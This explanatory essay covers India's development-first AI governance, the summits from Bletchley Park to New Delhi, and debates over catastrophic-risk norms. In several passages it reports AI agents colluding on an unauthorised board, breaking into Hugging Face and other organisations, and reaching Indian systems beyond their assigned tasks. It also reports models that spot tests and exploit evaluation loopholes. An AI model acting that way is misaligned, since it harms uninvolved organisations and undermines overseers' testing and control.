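# Development-first AI governance in India and the Global South, and its effect on catastrophic-risk norms

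## Catastrophic-risk norms and the summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Development-first AI governance is the view that AI rules should first secure access, adoption and economic benefit for countries that lack them. Its most prominent advocate is the Indian government, which hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. This was the fourth in a series of global AI summits and the first in a developing country. The series began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where governments discussed whether the most capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe. By the New Delhi summit, the main subject had become how to spread the benefits of AI.

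People disagree about whether that change did any harm. The answer depends partly on what governments and companies had agreed to before New Delhi, and on who had joined those agreements.

### What the norm asks of developers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale. People might misuse a model, for example to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. People might also lose control of a model, so that it acts against their wishes and they cannot correct it or shut it down.

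Since 2023, a shared expectation has grown that frontier developers should test for catastrophic risk, set limits in advance, and hold back any model that exceeds them. This is the catastrophic-risk norm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk-management measures remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legally required.

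The limits are usually capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. For example, a company might decide before training a model that it will add safeguards if the model could meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon. Testers then try to get that help from the model. If they succeed, or cannot rule out that the model could provide it, the company adds the safeguards before release. Several companies did roughly this in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Setting the limit early matters because a company that has already paid for a model has a strong incentive to interpret its test results favorably.

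This can go wrong in at least two ways. First, the tests may miss the ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models now commonly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes testing before release less reliable than it was. Second, the company may move the threshold once a model reaches it. Companies mostly write their own thresholds, so outsiders can usually do little except complain.

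### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The Bletchley Park meeting was small, with 100 participants according to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) and more than 150 according to Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union joined the declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as the areas of greatest concern. It also gave frontier developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met through testing and evaluation.

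The Bletchley Declaration contained the testing part of the norm, but no thresholds and no promise to withhold models, and the governments reserved the right to differ according to "national circumstances". China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all joined. The signatories also welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity and close "the development gap". Development was a minor theme of the summits from the start, before India hosted in 2026.

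The Bletchley summit gave rise to AI safety institutes, public bodies that test AI models and research their risks. The UK, the United States, Singapore and the EU were among those that set one up. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, calls this wave the "Bletchley effect". It adds that countries and companies at Bletchley agreed to state-led testing of new models before deployment.

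The other is the *International AI Safety Report*. The Bletchley governments asked for a shared body of evidence, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the group that writes it. An interim version appeared in time for the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Over 100 experts contribute, and a panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations gives only technical advice on the drafts. The writers control the content and make no policy recommendations, which is probably why so many governments have continued to take part.

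The 2026 edition lists panel nominees from Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia, as well as from China and the UK, but none from the United States. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, wrote a foreword that names model evaluations, dangerous-capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments as practical ways to reduce high-impact failures. A foreword commits a minister to very little, but he publicly used the norm's vocabulary in the same month as the New Delhi summit.

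South Korea and the UK held the second summit in Seoul in May 2024, and there the norm took its full shape. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy from an online archive of AI governance documents, runs through the steps in order:

- assess the risks of a frontier model before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
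- set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate mitigation, and explain how the company chose them;
- describe the safeguards that will keep risk below the thresholds;
- develop or deploy further only if the remaining risk stays below them.

The UK government announced that the companies had committed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard would suffice. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit.

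The commitments are voluntary, and the companies kept the right to change their approach as long as they publicly explained why. They promised to take advice on thresholds, as appropriate, from their "home governments", meaning those of the countries where they are headquartered. They also promised to share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, including their home governments. A government with no frontier developer based in its country is not guaranteed a role, even if many of its citizens use the models.

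India signed only one of the two texts that governments agreed at Seoul, and accounts of the summit often confuse the two. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration. India did not join them, so Singh and colleagues list it as a notable omission. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer Ministerial Statement, whose signatories included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The Australian government published the full text in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

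The Ministerial Statement is the stronger of the two on catastrophic risk. Ministers accepted a role in identifying thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without mitigation. They named two dangers: a model could help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight, for instance by deception or by copying itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. China took part in the discussions but is not listed as a signatory in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. By mid-2024, India had therefore gone further than China on thresholds, at least on paper.

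### Paris and New Delhi

France hosted the third summit in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-host, and called it the AI Action Summit. Public interest, sustainability and access to infrastructure took up much of the agenda, which gave little space to the severe-risk thresholds that ministers had promised to work on. A week before the meeting, the AI-policy publication Transformer reported in *Leaked* that a draft of the final statement it had obtained barely mentioned AI risks, and that experts saw a wasted opportunity.

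The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it took off. He said the world would spend roughly $700 billion on AI in 2028, and he expected more than half of it to go to the United States. The *Los Angeles Times* (2025), in *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, said the speech showed a "widening three-way rift" over the future of the technology.

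Neither the United States nor the UK signed the Paris statement, and their reasons were nearly opposite. Vance objected to regulation, while the British government, as Singh and colleagues recount, complained that the statement was unclear on global governance and did too little about national security. Days later the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025, months before the New Delhi summit, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

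India's summit, which closed on 21 February 2026, had about 600,000 recorded attendees, compared with a little over 1,000 in Paris. The organisers built the programme around three guiding principles, called "sutras" (people, planet and progress), and seven working groups, called "chakras". IndiaAI's official account, *About the Summit*, lists the working groups as human capital; inclusion for social empowerment; safe and trusted AI; resilience, innovation and efficiency; science; democratising AI resources; and AI for economic growth and social good.

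Of the seven themes, or "chakras", of the India–AI Impact Summit, at most part of one, "safe and trusted AI", covered catastrophic risk. The Indian government's description of that theme, in the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), concerns transparency, accountability and "shared safeguards for innovation", but it mentions a new IndiaAI Safety Institute, which is to do research and develop testing methods.

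Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Indian firm Sarvam AI, also signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the summit. They agreed to publish aggregated data on how people use their systems and to improve testing across under-represented languages and cultures. Both measures are useful, but neither sets a risk threshold or gives a reason to withhold a model.

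Singh and colleagues counted the references to AI safety in the main text of each summit. The table shows their counts beside the list of signatories. It also includes the second Seoul text, taken from the Australian government's page.

| Summit | Who endorsed the text | References to AI safety | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 | Russia |
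| Seoul, May 2024 (leaders' Declaration) | 10 countries and the EU | 14 | India, China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa |
| Seoul, May 2024 (Ministerial Statement) | 27 countries and the EU | not counted | China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 | United States, UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 92 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development | 0 | none among the G7, China and Russia |

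Every G7 country, China and Russia endorsed the New Delhi text. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reported 88 endorsements when the summit closed, and the number rose afterwards. The New Delhi text has the most signatories of the summit texts and is the only one that never uses the word "safety", though counting words is a crude way to measure commitment.

### Who builds frontier models, and the idea of a third pole

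Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models. The sixteen firms that signed at Seoul also included a few from Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, but none from India, Africa or Latin America. India has model builders, including Sarvam AI, but no Indian model ranks among the most capable. The Press Information Bureau describes a public portal through which startups and researchers can use more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI, at subsidised prices.

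For most governments, diffusion, the spread of AI use through an economy, is a more pressing matter than building new models. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but Bengio and colleagues estimate that the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Development-first governance is largely a response to that gap.

"Global South" means the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East, taken as a political grouping. Its members often disagree and have different things at stake. Two companies from the United Arab Emirates signed the Seoul commitments, for example, but none from Kenya or Nigeria did.

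A "third pole" would be a group of states, led or claimed by India, with an AI agenda separate from those of Washington and Beijing. Singh and colleagues describe India as the steward of a "third way" between the major AI powers. Alanoca and Okolo describe a "third path" of "middle powers", a phrase the summit took from a speech by Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada. Canada is not in the Global South, so "middle powers" and "Global South" don't cover the same countries. It is an open question whether any such bloc exists beyond the speeches.

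The question matters because it affects convergence, the process by which governments with different political systems come to expect the same safety conduct of frontier developers. A third pole could weaken convergence. Development and safety would compete for limited summit time, a text that 90 governments can sign will tend to contain only what none of them objects to, and a frontier power that dislikes safety commitments can endorse a development agenda and look cooperative. A third pole could also widen convergence. A norm that only a few rich countries uphold is easy to dismiss as a way of keeping others out, and governments that get something they want from the process may be more willing to back its demands on developers. The Seoul Ministerial Statement is some evidence that convergence could widen, because about ten developing countries signed a text on severe-risk thresholds that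 also promised them a share of the benefits.

### Washington, London and Beijing

China did not endorse either of the Seoul texts, and the United States and the UK did not endorse the Paris text, so the signatures don't support the view that India broke up a frontier-risk agenda the three countries shared. All three endorsed the main text at only two of the four summits, Bletchley Park and New Delhi, and those two texts are the furthest apart on catastrophic risk.

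The US, British and Chinese governments also differ in their present positions. The US government relies on companies to police themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology chiefs signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The British government treats frontier risk mainly as a national-security problem and tests models through its AI Security Institute, but it listed no frontier AI bill in its *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026. The Chinese government regulates AI services at home and has agreed to government-to-government talks on AI with the United States, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

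### The incidents and the call of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

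On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One of them, Mythos 5, released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

These incidents were not catastrophes, but they are awkward for the norm because testing, its first requirement, harmed organisations that had no part in the tests. They were also small-scale but real cases of loss of control, which until then had only been forecast.

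On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", as the Indian news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*.

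Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, implying that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Although a company can invite evaluators in by itself, it cannot coordinate an industry alone. Global cooperation requires governments, and most of them have no frontier developer to restrain.

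## The Indian government's case for putting development first

On 21 September 2026, nine days after Amodei published his essay, unnamed officials at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology responded to that month's call for restraint by telling reporters that India had no reason to slow down. Indian officials and others who share their view had been making the case for this position since before the New Delhi summit. The case contains at least five arguments, which speakers tend not to distinguish. Some are much stronger than others, and a couple of them give India as much reason to want restraint from frontier developers as to resist it.

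The main officials making the government's case are Vaishnaw, the minister; S. Krishnan, his ministry's top civil servant; and Abhishek Singh, who runs the government's AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, and was a lead organiser of the summit. Indian businesspeople and analysts often explain the arguments more fully than the officials do.

### Benefits that do not arrive

The opportunity-cost argument probably matters most to the Indian government. It holds that delaying useful AI does some harm, even though nobody records that harm as an AI incident. If an AI tool could help a village health worker spot a disease earlier, or help a shopkeeper qualify for a loan, each year without it does some harm. A government that delays AI for safety should take that harm into account.

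Ravi Venkatesan, founder of the Indian research group Institute for Human Flourishing, made the case for putting development first in CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’*. For most Indian workers, he said, "the risk is too little diffusion, not too much". He added that restraint at home would not stop foreign companies from selling AI to Indian customers. It would only keep Indian firms and workers from sharing in the gains, and small and informal businesses would lose the most. IT and business-process services, India's largest export industry, face similar pressure. Indian firms in the industry earned about $315 billion in the 2026 financial year, and Achyuta Ghosh of the advisory firm HFS Research told CNA that their foreign clients already expect faster work at lower cost. If Indian firms don't automate, some of that work will go to competitors that do.

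Officials elsewhere make the same argument about access. At the New Delhi summit, Philip Thigo, the Kenyan president's technology envoy, said Kenya is among the largest users of ChatGPT subscriptions, but many people can't afford the price of about $20 a month. He asked companies to charge less in poorer countries, according to Outlook Business' *Global South Must Build Its Own Multilingual AI Models* (2026).

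These are good arguments against slowing the use of AI in India, but the call of September 2026 was about the pace at which a few companies build more capable models. Srikanth Velamakanni, the head of India's software industry association Nasscom, said that month that Indian companies would have five to ten years of AI left to implement even if innovation stopped at once (Business Today, *India Inc has 5–10 years of AI implementation runway*, 2026). He was not arguing for a pause, but if he is right, a pause in frontier development would do India fairly little harm for several years. Similarly, Malu, Nath and Barik report in an opinion article, *India leads in AI adoption, but can it lead in AI expertise?*, that officials have identified 762 uses for AI across 62 ministries and do not yet count any of them as in production. Existing models could presumably handle many of those uses.

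A defender could reply that newer models also tend to be cheaper and better at Indian languages, so stopping progress would slow diffusion too. That seems partly right, but developers can lower prices and add languages without making a model more dangerous.

There is also some doubt about how much benefit would be lost through delay. Ghosh described how Indian IT firms have long hired large numbers of graduates for testing, maintenance and basic coding, and trained them on the job. Firms are now hiring fewer of them. Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India told CNA that the country's main labour-force survey cannot show how AI is changing particular occupations. So the government is weighing what would be lost through delay against risks it considers speculative, without good data on how AI affects jobs.

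### "The worst has not come true"

A week before the summit, Abhishek Singh told Transformer that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park". He accepted that the risks still existed, citing Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as evidence, but said that over the previous two years "the worst has not come true". According to Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much*, he also insisted that the safety of frontier models remained "on the table", so his claim was about how much priority to give the risks.

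Two years without an AI catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of one were 5% a year, which would be alarmingly high, two such years would still be about 90% likely. Singh's observation counts against predictions of a disaster by 2025, but it does little to rule out the lower estimates that would still justify testing and thresholds. Bengio and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Singh's remark shows that he was more worried about acting too early.

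Events since February, starting with the agent break-ins of July, have weakened the argument. Similar intrusions at Indian organisations became public in October. CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response agency, announced on the 15th that several AI companies had told it about models that went beyond their assigned tasks during testing and reached live Indian systems. The models read business records that included personal information, as reported in The Indian Express' *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data*. A senior official later said that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents*.

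Singh could fairly say that this was nowhere near the worst. CERT-In's early assessment was that the companies' quick warnings had limited the damage. The models got in through ordinary weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and overly broad cloud permissions, that any competent human intruder could have used.

But none of the affected organisations had noticed the intrusions. Nobody in India knew of them until the AI companies reviewed their own tests and reported what they found. The argument that disasters haven't happened assumes that someone would know if one were starting. The failure to detect these intrusions is a better reason to distrust that argument than the size of the incidents.

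### Nothing to pause

In their reply on 21 September, ministry officials said there was "no reason we should pause any of our research" because "we are not at the frontier end of it", according to Rediff. They said the trouble came from frontier models, which India had never necessarily meant to build, and that the country wanted applications and models that would work for its own people. They also said the government was concerned about safety.

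The Indian government is right that India is far behind in AI. Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) shows the gap in investment. The Indian company Sarvam AI's two main models have 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, a rough measure of its size), which makes them far smaller than the leading models. It would also make little sense to halt research on crop advice or Tamil speech recognition because an American company's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

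However, hardly anyone had asked India to do that. Amodei's proposals were for companies at the frontier, and the officials, as Rediff reported them, took no position on whether India would support limits on those companies. Their own premise suggests that perhaps it should. If the danger comes from frontier models and India builds none, India could ask for testing and thresholds with almost no burden on its own researchers. In *Why India needs to keep its AI push going*, a Business Standard article that mostly defends the government's position, Kumari notes that India could use a slower period at the frontier to expand its computing power, develop models for local needs and strengthen its security.

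Some Indians who oppose waiting have other reasons. Sridhar Vembu, a co-founder of the software company Zoho, thinks a worldwide pause is unlikely and that India should keep its options open and spend on basic research. Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of Sarvam, called AI a "weapon system" and said that India should speed up and build its own defences against it. Kumari reports both views. Kumar's case for speed rests on the dangers of advanced AI, so it differs from the ministry's and would still apply if India reached the frontier.

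That could matter sooner than the ministry's reply suggests, because Sarvam has said it plans to build a model with a trillion parameters. Size alone would not put such a model at the frontier, but "we are not at the frontier" describes India in 2026 and does not address what an Indian company should do if it reaches it.

### Who writes the rules

Many people in developing countries suspect that rules written by the leaders in a technology will protect their lead. Indian officials usually express this by claiming a role in writing the rules. On 23 October Vaishnaw told a conference in Delhi that no single country could write rules for a technology without borders, and that any initiative "has to be globally aligned". He said India would take part as one of the "top three or top four AI ecosystems in the world", according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*.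 This fits a little awkwardly with the ministry's statement a month earlier, because India claims a top-four place when countries discuss who should write the rules but says it is well behind when they discuss who should slow down. Both claims can be true, since a country can use a lot of AI without building the best models, but the government chooses which one to stress.

*The Global South can shape AI in practical terms*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy blog, calls for the summit to let developing countries set priorities "rather than simply respond to frameworks developed elsewhere". Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, made a milder version of the point in New Delhi when he said that coordination had to include these countries to prevent gaps in accountability. Amitabh Kant, who used to run the Indian government's policy think tank, said that India supplies nearly 33%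 of the data that global companies use to refine their language models, and that those companies could eventually sell the improved models back at high prices. Outlook Business gives no source for his figure.

Safety rules could protect a lead in at least two ways. They could impose testing and audit costs that large companies can absorb but small ones can't afford, or a leading country could cite safety as a reason to cut off access to its models. In June 2026 the United States restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national-security grounds, then lifted the restrictions, and access began to return in July, according to NDTV's *India Weighs US-Style Frontier AI Safeguards As Government Prepares New Law*. An Indian company that depends on such a model has good reason to care who makes these decisions.

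The argument is weak, though, as an objection to the catastrophic-risk norm itself. The commitments that companies made at Seoul put the burden on frontier developers, and a 30-billion-parameter speech or language model is unlikely to come near a threshold for helping people make biological weapons. If frontier developers did hold back their most dangerous models, the gap between them and Indian companies would shrink. The Trump administration seems to agree, since it has opposed a halt on the ground that slowing down would undermine American leadership and help China. Its opposition is some evidence against the idea that frontier restraint protects the leaders.

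The argument is stronger when applied to how rules are drafted. Suppose a rule defined a frontier model by the computing power used in training and set the threshold at today's level. Leading companies would have passed it before the rule existed, while Sarvam might reach it a few years later and face the full cost of complying. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would avoid much of this problem. NDTV reports that Indian officials now face the same choice in writing India's own laws, since they would have to define a frontier model before they could regulate one.

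Vaishnaw offered the nuclear industry as a template for AI governance because countries had agreed on principles there. He was probably thinking of reactor safety. But India has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, and Indian governments have long called it discriminatory. That experience is a good reason for India to want a say in AI rules while other countries are still drafting them.

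### Fraud, deepfakes and exclusion

The remaining argument is that AI already harms people in more ordinary ways. Early in October Vaishnaw said that deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) would be a major focus of new regulation and called them a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society", according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). The OECD blog post argues that, for most people, extinction is a less urgent question than whether the systems they meet in clinics, schools and welfare offices are reliable and useful. India has 22 official languages, and Kant warned that AI built for a few dominant languages would shut out large populations.

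Fraud is a large problem in India, although nobody seems to know how much of it involves AI. Malu and colleagues claim that India has adopted AI "really fast in cyber-crime" while useful applications lag. They note that phone operators flagged 24.4 billion spam calls and messages between April and June 2026, and that complaints still rose by about 40%. Those figures cover spam of every kind, however. Bengio and colleagues consider AI-assisted scams well documented but find limited systematic data on how common or severe they are.

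A ministry with few specialists may be right to start with these harms, but that doesn't mean the catastrophic-risk norm gets in the way. These harms also overlap with catastrophic ones more than the argument implies. CERT-In described a criminal campaign against Indian organisations in which attackers used AI tools to cut the time between breaking in and doing damage from several days to a few hours. The attackers wanted money, as in ordinary fraud, but they drew on the same hacking ability that frontier developers test for when they decide whether a model is safe to release. An agency that can investigate either kind of harm is much better prepared for the other.

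People who worry mainly about discrimination, surveillance and workers' rights instead complain that the government cites present harms without doing enough about them. Its budget gives that complaint some support.

### The AI Governance Guidelines

The ministry published the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, three months before the summit. A committee it had set up in July wrote them. According to PIB, the government's press office, they include principles, issues and recommendations, and an action plan. The seven principles are trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; "understandable by design"; and safety, resilience and sustainability. Mondaq's *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines* explains that they come from a report by a Reserve Bank of India committee. That report advised the financial sector, and the guidelines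 apply its principles to the whole economy.

The principle "Innovation over restraint" states the development-first view most plainly. When the Guidelines came out, Krishnan said the government had consciously avoided prescriptive regulation at that stage, and would consult widely and strengthen existing laws, according to Mondaq's *MeitY releases India AI governance guidelines*. The Guidelines therefore created no new legal duties. Companies remained bound by laws on information technology, data protection and crime, and by the rules of sector regulators such as the Reserve Bank.

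The Guidelines cover loss of control, but briefly. Lukmaan IAS, a company that coaches candidates for the civil-service examinations, lists it as one of six categories of risk in its summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines*. The others are malicious use, bias, failures of transparency, systemic risks and national security. The consultancy EY's *AI governance guidelines* notes a strong emphasis on human control of AI systems, qualified by "as far as possible".

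Lukmaan's summary also describes a plan for an India-specific risk assessment built on real-world evidence of harm. This approach makes sense for deepfakes or biased lending, but for catastrophic risk it builds Singh's argument into the method. Nobody can have real-world evidence of a catastrophe before one occurs, so an assessor who follows the method strictly will rank such risks near the bottom. Frontier developers' tests of unreleased models are meant to fill that gap, but the Indian government had no part in them.

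A year later the government had acted on several of the recommendations. It created a coordinating group of ministries and an expert committee, according to Mint's *AI governance*, and in February 2026 it gave online platforms new duties on deepfakes. The Reserve Bank published draft rules on the risks of models that banks use. These measures fit the government's stated priorities, and none is aimed at frontier developers.

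### The IndiaAI Mission

The Mission is where most of the money goes. The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees over five years. A crore is ten million, so this is about 104 billion rupees, or a little over $1 billion. Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* gives the breakdown:

| Part of the Mission | Budget, crore rupees | Share of total |
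|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Foundation models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Finance for startups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

The safety line covers work on risk assessment, privacy, explainability and bias. These are mostly the everyday harms that the government says should come first, but they receive about one rupee in every 500 of the Mission's money. Regulation does cost far less than GPUs, the Reserve Bank and other regulators pay for their own work, and a small budget can still support good work. Even so, it is hard to argue from these figures that India has moved its safety effort from distant risks to present ones, because very little of the Mission's money goes to either.

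By mid-2026 the Mission had selected 20 proposals for Indian models, twelve large and eight small, and approved subsidised computing for 237 projects. These projects had access to about 9.3 million GPU hours, according to *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, which also counted 62 prototypes and 20 AI systems in use. The pool of GPUs had grown to more than 45,000 by June. In November the ministry unveiled three more models: EKA-1, with 26 billion parameters, for mathematics, coding and reasoning, and two smaller ones called Dhīr. Customers can run EKA-1 offline, and Krishnan expected models like these to help businesses that had been slow to adopt AI. In August Modi announced a target of training ten million young people in AI skills within a year.

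Much of the computing power seems to be idle. 9.3 million hours would keep 45,000 GPUs busy for about nine days. An October analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, cited by Financial Express, found that nearly 80% of the Mission's GPUs were unused, even at subsidised prices. Rhodium says this is because large Indian IT firms prefer foreign cloud services, few startups train their own models, and most of the AI products that Indians use run on foreign servers.

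The government has also spent slowly on the Mission. It spent 19.25 crore rupees in the 2025 financial year, cut the next year's budget from 2,000 crore to 800 crore, and set aside 1,000 crore for the year after that. Even if it spends all of this, it will have used less than a fifth of the Mission's total budget after three years.

The Mission's record is the most direct evidence on the opportunity-cost argument. Indians are missing out on benefits from AI, as the government says, but the causes visible in the record are weak demand, a shortage of private capital and slow public spending. Safety rules on frontier models are not among them, and it is difficult to see how an agreement about dangerous capabilities would have left more GPUs idle.

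### The foreword, the reporting rules and the proposed law

Vaishnaw's foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* appeared in the same month as Singh's remark that the worst had not come true, but it gave safety a higher place than Singh's interview did. Vaishnaw endorsed thresholds and evaluations and called safety and security "critical priorities" as AI systems grow more capable. He wrote that frameworks for managing the risks were still immature and that governments had to close the gaps in evidence "alongside innovation". He also connected safety to India's own goals, including fair access to computing power and data. The foreword is compatible with the development-first view, but it treats access and safety as parts of one bargain.

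When asked about agents that acted beyond their instructions, the ministry officials who saw no reason to pause said the duty to report cyber incidents already covered such cases. They also said the government was tightening the "norms, timeframe and content" of reports. On 4 November, CERT-In then published 107 pages of guidelines for auditing AI systems. Auditors are to sort systems into four levels of risk, based partly on how autonomous the systems are and whether people could reverse the damage. Organisations must report AI security incidents within six hours and keep logs for 180 days.

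This is less of a change than it sounds. The six-hour deadline dates from 2022, and the guidelines as a whole legally bind only the auditors on CERT-In's approved list, not the companies that build AI, according to Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI*. Early in 2023 only 15 entities had reported incidents within the deadline, according to The Quint's opinion article *CERT-In's AI Audit Rules Need Teeth*. According to the same article, the six hours begin only when an organisation notices an incident, and the victims disclosed in October had noticed nothing. The rule would therefore have produced no reports in those cases. The AI companies reported them voluntarily.

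The larger change is that the government now says it wants a law. In December 2025 Krishnan said that it was planning no dedicated AI statute. By July 2026 he was saying that existing laws had dealt with the first challenges but that India might need new legislation as the risks changed (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). On 23 October Vaishnaw went further, saying that "the risks of AI have crossed a threshold", that people had to keep control of AI agents and models, and that there had to be "some equivalent of stopping things if they go out of control". He did not say who would do the stopping, but his language was much closer to that of the Seoul ministers than to Singh's in February.

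Within days, officials told NDTV that the law might put the most powerful models under a separate framework, with testing before release and safeguards proportionate to a model's abilities. In mid-November, NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* reported that the idea was still under consideration and that a consultation paper could appear the following month. If India adopted it, a government with no frontier developer of its own to pause would be asking foreign developers to prove that their models were safe enough to sell to Indians.

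The government might not adopt it. In early October, Vaishnaw first promised the paper within a month. On 24 November, officials said that it was still going through internal checks and that they wanted to use existing laws where possible to avoid adding to the regulatory burden. NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute* lists their priorities as support for AI development, gaps in current law, liability for harm and standards for testing.

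## Critics who put rights and redistribution first

In July 2026, civil-society groups asked governments in Geneva for binding rules on AI companies everywhere. Four months later, Indian officials listed liability for AI harms among their priorities. These groups, and scholars who share their outlook, agree with the Indian government that AI rules should start with the harms people already suffer and that a few rich countries have too much say. But they reject the government's idea of development, because they think cheap access to foreign AI products enlarges foreign companies' markets without giving anyone in India much control. They are also wary of the frontier-risk agenda, which in their view lets companies make voluntary promises about future dangers and carry on as before.

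### Access without power

*Democratisation must mean power, not just access*, published in Deccan Herald before the New Delhi summit, defines democratisation as "the power to choose, not simply the opportunity to use". If a state government used an algorithm to decide who gets a food ration, a chatbot in every applicant's language would widen access, but applicants would gain some power if they could see why the algorithm rejected them and hold an official responsible for its mistakes. The article offers India's social audits, through which citizens already scrutinise government schemes, as a model.

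The AI Now Institute, a research group based in New York, made a similar case a month before the summit. Its main example is India's digital public infrastructure, the state-backed systems for identity, payments and data exchange that India promotes to other developing countries. Google Pay and the Walmart-owned PhonePe dominate the payments system, which supporters present as a challenge to the big technology companies. AI Now also says that algorithms controlling access to welfare have shut people out of benefits, with little accountability. The payments example seems weaker than the welfare one, since Indians got a payments system that many companies can build on. Still, it shows that a government can build an open system and leave private companies in control of how people use it.

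*India the Olympics of AI*, from Harvard's Ash Center, criticises speakers in New Delhi for equating the spread of AI tools with democracy, since authoritarian governments can spread AI quickly too. Domestic critics go further. *India's Global AI Pitch Masks a Troubling Reality at Home*, in Tech Policy Press, describes growing surveillance of religious minorities under a government that promises to democratise AI.

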